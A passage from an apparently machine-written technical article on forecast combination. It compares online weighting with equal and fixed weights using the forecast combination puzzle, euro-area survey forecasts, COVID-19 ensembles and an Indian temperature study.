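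The blocks have to be much longer than the horizon. Suppose the correlation between loss differences of 24-step forecasts falls linearly from 1 to zero over 24 rounds, as it does for sums over overlapping periods. The standard error of the mean is then 4.9 times as large as it would be if the rounds were independent. Blocks of 24 rounds capture about two-thirds of the mean's variance, and blocks of 120 capture about 93%.

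A record with one large break, however many rounds it covers, provides only one example of how a method handles such a change, and bootstrapping cannot supply more. A convincing test of adaptation therefore needs several breaks, or several series that changed at different times.

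## Testing online weights against fixed averages

Whether online weights help depends on what they replace. Experiments commonly use four baselines, each of which keeps its weights constant throughout the test.

| Baseline | Data behind the weights | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | The forecasters differed enough for weights to matter |
| Weights fitted once | Outcomes before the test | Newer outcomes improved on the old weights |
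| Best single forecaster in hindsight | Outcomes from the test | Combining was better than a perfect choice of one forecaster |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | Outcomes from the test | Following changes gained more than learning the weights cost |

The hindsight baselines are only benchmarks, because nobody could have issued their forecasts at the time. On the test data, the best fixed mixture never does worse than the other three, since each of them is also a constant set of weights. The order of the other three varies. For example, equal weights can do much better than the best single forecaster when five good models have independent errors, but worse when one model is terrible.

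An online method can beat equal weights just by learning that one forecaster is always poor. Weights fitted once would also downweight that forecaster, so a study that reports only the gain over equal weights can't show that adapting to changes in the series helped.

How a study constructs its fixed weights also matters. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) compares time-varying weights with equal weights and with Bayesian model averaging, computed over both the full sample and a rolling 24-month window. Over a long sample, Bayesian averaging gives nearly all the weight to one model, so the full-sample version is closer to the best single forecaster in hindsight than to the best mixture.

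### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed weighting forecasts based on their past errors, but economists have since found equal weights hard to beat. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the puzzle's name to Stock and Watson, who used it in 2004 for the repeated finding that simple combinations outperform sophisticated adaptive ones. Smith and Wallis give the best-known explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009). They argue that estimating weights from a limited record introduces errors that can reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it.

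Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances σ_1² and σ_2², and their errors have covariance c. If the first has weight w, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²σ_1² + (1 − w)²σ_2² + 2w(1 − w)c

The combined forecast's error variance is lowest at w* = (σ_2² − c)/V, where V = σ_1² + σ_2² − 2c is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Any other constant weight w adds (w − w*)² V. An estimated weight ŵ that averages w* but varies from sample to sample adds var(ŵ) V. In *The forecast combination puzzle*, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues derive this term for weights that are independent of the new forecasts. Equal weights are therefore better whenever the standard deviation of ŵ exceeds the distance between w* and one half.

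For example, suppose the error variances are 4 and 5 and the covariance is 3. Then V is 3 and w* is 2/3. The expected squared error is 3.67 with the best weights and 3.75 with equal weights, so weighting can reduce it by at most about 2%. If ŵ is estimated from n independent rounds, its variance is about 3.67/(3n), which adds about 3.67/n to the expected squared error. It takes about 44 rounds for this increase to fall to 0.083, the difference between equal and best weights.

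| Weights | 30 rounds of data | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 3.79 | 3.70 | 3.67 |
| Estimated, ignoring the covariance | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.70 |

In the last row, each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to its estimated error variance. On average this gives the better forecaster a weight of about 0.56 instead of 0.67, so it never captures the full gain, but the estimated weight is much less noisy. Smith and Wallis recommend this simplification. Shrinking the estimated optimal weight towards one half also works. With 30 rounds, the best amount of shrinkage puts the weight 40% of the way from one half to the estimate, which also gives an error of 3.72.

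The result changes quickly if one forecaster is clearly better. If the second error variance is 9 instead of 5, w* rises to 0.86 and can reduce equal weights' error by 19%. Fewer than ten rounds are then enough for this reduction to outweigh the error added by estimating the weights.

The error from estimating weights grows with the number of forecasters. With K forecasters there are K − 1 free weights, and estimating them from n rounds adds about (K − 1)/n of the minimum error variance. For five forecasters and 30 rounds, that is about 13%.

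Claeskens and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated series in which each value equals φ_1 times the previous value, plus φ_2 times the one before that, plus noise. One forecaster used only the previous value, and the other only the one before that. The researchers estimated the weights from 30 observations and ran the simulation a million times for each setting. Each forecaster used the true parameters of its own model, so all the estimation error came from the weights. The table shows error variances.

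| φ_1, φ_2 | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring the covariance | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 1.772 | 1.675 | 1.672 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first two settings, the forecasters were about equally good, and estimating the optimal weights raised the error variance by 3% to 4%, close to the formula's 1/n. In the last setting, one forecaster was much better, and estimating the weights reduced the error variance by 16%. Ignoring the covariance raised the error variance very little in the first two settings and still gave most of the reduction in the other two.

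The same argument applies to probabilistic forecasts because the CRPS of a linear pool is also quadratic in the weights. For two forecasters, V becomes the average of ∫ (F_1(x) − F_2(x))² dx, and the comparison is still between the noise in ŵ and the distance from w* to one half.

### What the puzzle means for online weights

With a long enough record, estimating constant weights adds negligible error. The added error never becomes negligible for an aggregator that discounts old data, because a discount with memory h uses the equivalent of only about 2h rounds. With K forecasters, fitting the weights by discounted least squares adds about (K − 1)/(2h) of the minimum error variance in every round. For five forecasters and a memory of 50 rounds, the increase is 4%. In the two-forecaster example, if nothing changes, weights fitted with a memory shorter than about 22 rounds do worse than equal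 weights.

Change also makes constant weights less reliable. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists structural breaks among the likely reasons estimated weights perform erratically. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) credits the economist Allan Timmermann with observing that the nonstationarity that makes weights unstable is also a reason to combine forecasts. If online weights take too long to learn after a break, the break can therefore weaken the case for weights fitted once without strengthening the case for online weights.

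Statistical tests make the forecast combination puzzle look stronger than it is. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasters whose optimal weights were 0.25 and 0.75, then tested whether estimated optimal weights beat equal ones. At every sample size below 1,000, the test found a difference in fewer than half of the simulations, for both squared error and the log score. A result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that equal weights are as good as estimated ones.

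Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the usual two-step procedure of fitting each model separately and then fitting the weights. Fitting the models and weights together avoids the problem, and it eliminated the puzzle in their example with S&P 500 returns. But only someone who controls the models can do this, which rules it out for most combinations of forecasts from different organisations.

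Testing weights on the same data used to estimate them exaggerates the benefit of weighting. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), estimated optimal weights had the best in-sample fit of the one-step methods. The theory predicts this whether or not the weights are useful, because fitting K − 1 weights lowers the in-sample error by about as much as estimation noise raises the error on new data.

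Correcting an average forecast can also improve it without changing the weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that a simple correction of the mean forecast, with a coefficient around 0.5, often improved accuracy materially. Optimal-weight combinations that had done poorly on new data also became competitive once corrected. A fair comparison therefore applies the same correction to both the equal average and the online combination.

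### Professional forecasts for the euro area

The European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects economists' forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation every quarter. Ten years of data contain only 40 outcomes for each horizon. According to the formula, estimating optimal weights for 20 forecasters would raise the error variance nearly 50% above its minimum, and the formula underestimates the increase for samples that small.

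*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) compared the survey's simple average with weights based on past performance, least-squares weights, trimmed means, principal components and Bayesian shrinkage. Only a few methods beat the average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

Someone who tries many methods will usually find one that beats the average by luck. Genre and colleagues therefore used White's reality check, which tests whether the best method's advantage is larger than the best advantage typically seen among the same number of useless methods. After making this adjustment, they cautioned against assuming that the improvements would last.

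Other work on the euro area is more favourable to weighting. Using data from before and after the global financial crisis, Hubrich and Skudelny (2016) found that performance-based weights outperformed simple averaging for inflation. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, computed optimal weights for the survey's growth and inflation forecasts, using squared error for point forecasts and a log score for densities. They conclude that optimal weights are viable even with many forecasters if the weights are positive and sum to one. These constraints act as shrinkage, like the shrinkage towards one half in the two-forecaster example.

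The evidence supports modest, constrained weighting for inflation but gives little reason to expect gains for growth or unemployment. None of these results shows that the weights need to change quickly.

### COVID-19 ensembles

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from dozens of teams every week, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the result. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested weights under real conditions, including late reports, revised data and forecasters that joined and left. They trained each ensemble only on the data available at the time.

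The main trained ensemble selected the ten forecasters with the best relative scores over the last 12 weeks. It weighted each in proportion to exp(−θ × relative score), with θ set each week to minimise the ensemble's past loss. The relative score was the pinball loss averaged over quantiles and rescaled so that a simple baseline forecaster scored 1. The untrained alternative took the median of all forecasters' predictions at each quantile level.

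The median mattered because some teams occasionally submitted absurd forecasts. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a backlog of old deaths as a sudden spike, and some models projected the spike forward. The equally weighted mean usually scored about as well as the median, but it sometimes failed badly. "Equal weights" can refer to either method, so it can describe baselines of quite different strength.

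During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, trained ensembles beat the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then fixed their choice of methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved death forecasts in the United States, but it made case forecasts worse there and made both worse in Europe.

Training the weights worked well for forecasts of deaths because a few models were consistently good. Reported cases give an early signal of later deaths, and the best models used it. Forecasts of cases had no comparable signal, and the best model changed with the phase of the epidemic.

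In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score, just after the trained ensemble had begun to give it more weight. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. When two forecasters swap places in accuracy, a ranking based on a 12-week window takes about six weeks to reverse, plus the delay before outcomes arrive, so the weights lagged behind a wave that turned within weeks.

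Ray and colleagues computed the best weights for each week in hindsight and found only weak correlation from one week to the next. Last week's best weights were therefore a poor guide to this week's, so adapting the weights faster by using a shorter memory would likely have helped little. Some of the variation was probably noise, since the best weights in hindsight also fit chance fluctuations in a single week's data.

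In a retrospective analysis, capping each forecaster's weight at 20% to 30% greatly improved the trained forecasts of cases, mainly near the peaks of waves. A 30% cap had little effect on forecasts of deaths. A 10% cap, which gives all ten selected forecasters equal weight, did not help. The Hub adopted trained weights for forecasting deaths in November 2021 and a 30% cap in January 2022.

Missing forecasts may also explain the European result. About half of the European forecasters covered only a few countries, so for many countries the trained ensemble contained only a few of its ten selected forecasters. Ray and colleagues suggest including all the forecasters or estimating weights separately for groups of countries. They didn't test the more complex online algorithms, which they thought needed more data than they had.

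### Temperature forecasts for India

Weather services have much more data, and a June 2026 study of temperature forecasts strongly supports online weights. *AdaWeather* (Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts of temperatures over India, 12 to 72 hours ahead, from five ensemble models: NVIDIA's FCN3, Google's FGN and GenCast, the European weather centre's IFS-ENS and Canada's GEM.

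The offline method combines the five models with a U-Net, a neural network for gridded data, trained on 2019–2022 and then left unchanged. It uses the models' means and standard deviations to set separate weights for each place and day. The online method, VT-MOS, updates its weights after each outcome. The hybrid adds the U-Net's forecast to the five models as a sixth forecaster, and VT-MOS combines all six.

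The aggregating algorithm competes with the best single forecaster because it keeps one weight per forecaster. VT-MOS competes with the best fixed mixture because it treats every possible mixture as a forecaster and spreads its weight over all of them. If every outcome and forecast lies in [a, b], its regret to the best fixed mixture of N forecasters over T rounds is at most

((b − a)(N − 1)/2) ln T + C

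where C depends on a, b and N but not on T. The proof extends the one for single forecasters.

1. The CRPS is mixable with η = 2/(b − a) for a continuous collection of forecasters as well as a finite one. The total loss is therefore at most −(1/η) ln of the average of exp(−η L(p)) over all mixtures p, where L(p) is the total loss of mixture p.
2. Mixtures close to the best one, p*, have similar losses. Within a distance of order 1/T, the total loss exceeds L(p*) by at most b − a.
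3. These mixtures make up a share of at least a constant times T^(−(N−1)) of all mixtures, because the weights can vary in N − 1 directions.
4. The average in step 1 is therefore at least a constant times T^(−(N−1)) exp(−η L(p*)). Taking the logarithm and dividing by η gives the bound.

If the loss is flat at p*, as it is when p* gives every forecaster positive weight, mixtures within a distance of order 1/√T of p* are close enough, and the leading term is half as large.

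Thorey and colleagues proved in 2017 that online ridge regression has regret of order ln T to the best fixed mixture under the CRPS, although *AdaWeather* presents its bound of this order as novel. Online ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise past CRPS plus a penalty on large weights, and these weights can be negative. For five forecasters, the leading term of the 2017 bound is about five times as large as in *AdaWeather*'s bound if the largest possible loss is b − a.

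Neither bound is very useful for two years of forecasts. For five models, 730 daily rounds and temperatures that span 50 degrees, the leading term of the VT-MOS bound is 100 × ln 730, or 659 degrees. That is 0.90 degrees a day, which is more than the average CRPS of equal weights in the test.

Anyone implementing VT-MOS should also check the scale of the losses. The printed combination formula contains terms of the form

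exp(−2 [F_p(y)² + S_p])

where F_p is the distribution function of mixture p and S_p is its total past loss. The theory requires exp(−2 F_p(y)² − 2S_p/(b − a)). The two agree only if b − a = 1, for example after rescaling all temperatures to lie between 0 and 1. If the range is 50 degrees and the losses are in degrees, the printed formula reacts to past losses 50 times as strongly as the theorem allows. The implementation also approximates the collection of all mixtures with 1,000 random ones, while the theorem assumes the exact calculation.

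### How much of the gain came from adapting?

The table shows the average CRPS in degrees for 2024 and 2025, over all of India and all six lead times.

| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the U-Net as a sixth forecaster | 0.503 |
| VT-MOS on the five models | 0.515 |
| U-Net alone | 0.541 |
| FCN3, the best single model | 0.583 |
| GEM | 0.615 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |
| FGN | 1.015 |
| GenCast | 1.026 |
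| IFS-ENS | 1.193 |

The hybrid's CRPS was 28% lower than that of equal weights, 14% lower than the best model's and 7% lower than the U-Net's. Adding the U-Net to the online method reduced the CRPS by 2%.

Three weak models put equal weights at a severe disadvantage. Because the CRPS is convex, an equal average of FCN3 and GEM could not have scored worse than the mean of their scores, 0.599. Dropping the weak models in advance would therefore have removed about half of the hybrid's advantage over equal weights. Earlier data would probably have been enough to identify which models to drop.

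The weak models' scores also barely changed with lead time. FCN3's CRPS rose from 0.474 at 12 hours to 0.652 at 72 hours, as expected, but IFS-ENS's stayed between about 1.18 and 1.20. This suggests a persistent local bias, perhaps from differences in how the datasets represent terrain. A simple bias correction at each location might have greatly improved these models and the equal average. The U-Net includes a bias term, but the raw models received no such correction.

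*AdaWeather* does not test constant weights fitted to earlier data, so it does not show how much of the gain came from learning during the test. The U-Net is the closest substitute, but its weights vary by place and day, and FGN's forecasts were available for only the last year of the U-Net's training data. VT-MOS weights all past losses equally, so its weights become nearly constant as the record grows. Its success is therefore better evidence for learning which models are good than for tracking changes in their accuracy.

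The comparison between online and offline weights looks closer in the results for ten cities. VT-MOS without the U-Net beat the U-Net in only four of them: Delhi, Jaipur, Lucknow and Ahmedabad. The hybrid beat the U-Net in nine, although the difference was often small. The tables are inconsistent about another baseline, Vovk's algorithm, which puts weights on single models. It easily beat equal weights over India as a whole, with a CRPS of 0.537, but lost to them in all ten cities.

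### Why online weights can beat the best fixed mixture

*AdaWeather* says of the best fixed mixture in hindsight, "No online combiner can outperform this oracle in expectation." This is wrong when the best weights change in a way that past outcomes help predict.

In the earlier example, one forecaster always predicts 18, another always predicts 22, and the outcome is 18 for fifty rounds and then 22 for fifty. If the first forecaster has weight w in a linear pool, the CRPS is 4(1 − w)² when the outcome is 18 and 4w² when it is 22. The best constant weight is one half, with a total loss of 100. An online rule that starts with equal weights and then puts all its weight on whichever forecaster was right in the last round loses 1 in round 1, 4 in round 51 and nothing otherwise, for a total loss of 5 and a regret of −95.

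The same can happen in expectation, even on a stationary series. Suppose the forecaster that was right in the last round is right again with probability 0.9. A weight of 0.9 on that forecaster gives an expected CRPS of 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Over a long series each forecaster is right about half the time, so the best fixed mixture has a CRPS of about 1 per round.

The statement holds for linear pools when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution. The past then contains no information about which weights will be best next, so no online rule can have a lower expected loss than the best constant weights. Choosing those weights in hindsight can only lower the benchmark's loss. But the hybrid includes a forecast from the U-Net, whose weights vary with the day's forecasts, so the hybrid could beat a fixed mixture of the five raw models even then.

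Online methods have beaten such benchmarks on real data, as MELO did on French electricity demand and the nonlinear combination did on the French wind farm.

On the Indian data, Dhanuka and colleagues measured regret to the best fixed mixture on one small region and found that it grew slowly, in a pattern that looked logarithmic. They chose the region where the hybrid's advantage over the U-Net was greatest, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of India. Elsewhere they used the best single model on each day in place of the best mixture and called this conservative. But a mixture can beat every single model. For example, if two models forecast 18 and 22 and the outcome is 20, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right.

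### When to prefer each approach

Equal weights are hardest to beat when there are few outcomes, many forecasters and only small differences in accuracy. They also work well when forecasters often enter and leave, or when the best forecaster changes before there are enough outcomes to identify it. A median or trimmed mean adds protection when some forecasts may be badly wrong. Weights fitted once are better when differences in accuracy are large and stable, particularly if the fitting method ignores covariances or shrinks the weights towards equality.

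Online weights are useful only if the best weights change enough to detect and the changes last long enough to use. To test for this, a designer can split the past record into blocks of L rounds, find the best weights in hindsight for each block, and compare their squared error with that of the best constant weights for the whole record. Even if nothing changes, the block weights for K forecasters will reduce the squared error by a fraction of about (K − 1)/L, because they fit noise. An online method that learns from L rounds adds about the same amount in estimation error. The block weights should therefore improve on the constant ones by clearly more than 2(K − 1)/L, with some extra to cover the delay in responding to changes. For five forecasters, the threshold is 16% for blocks of 50 rounds and 4% for blocks of 200. It is lower for constrained or shrunken weights, which are less noisy.

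If the record is too short to choose between the equal average and the online combination, an aggregator can combine the two. For temperatures within a 50-degree range, the aggregating algorithm's total CRPS will exceed that of the better one by at most 25 × ln 2, or 17.3 degrees. Over two years of daily forecasts, this is 0.024 degrees a day, about 3% of the CRPS of equal weights in the Indian test.
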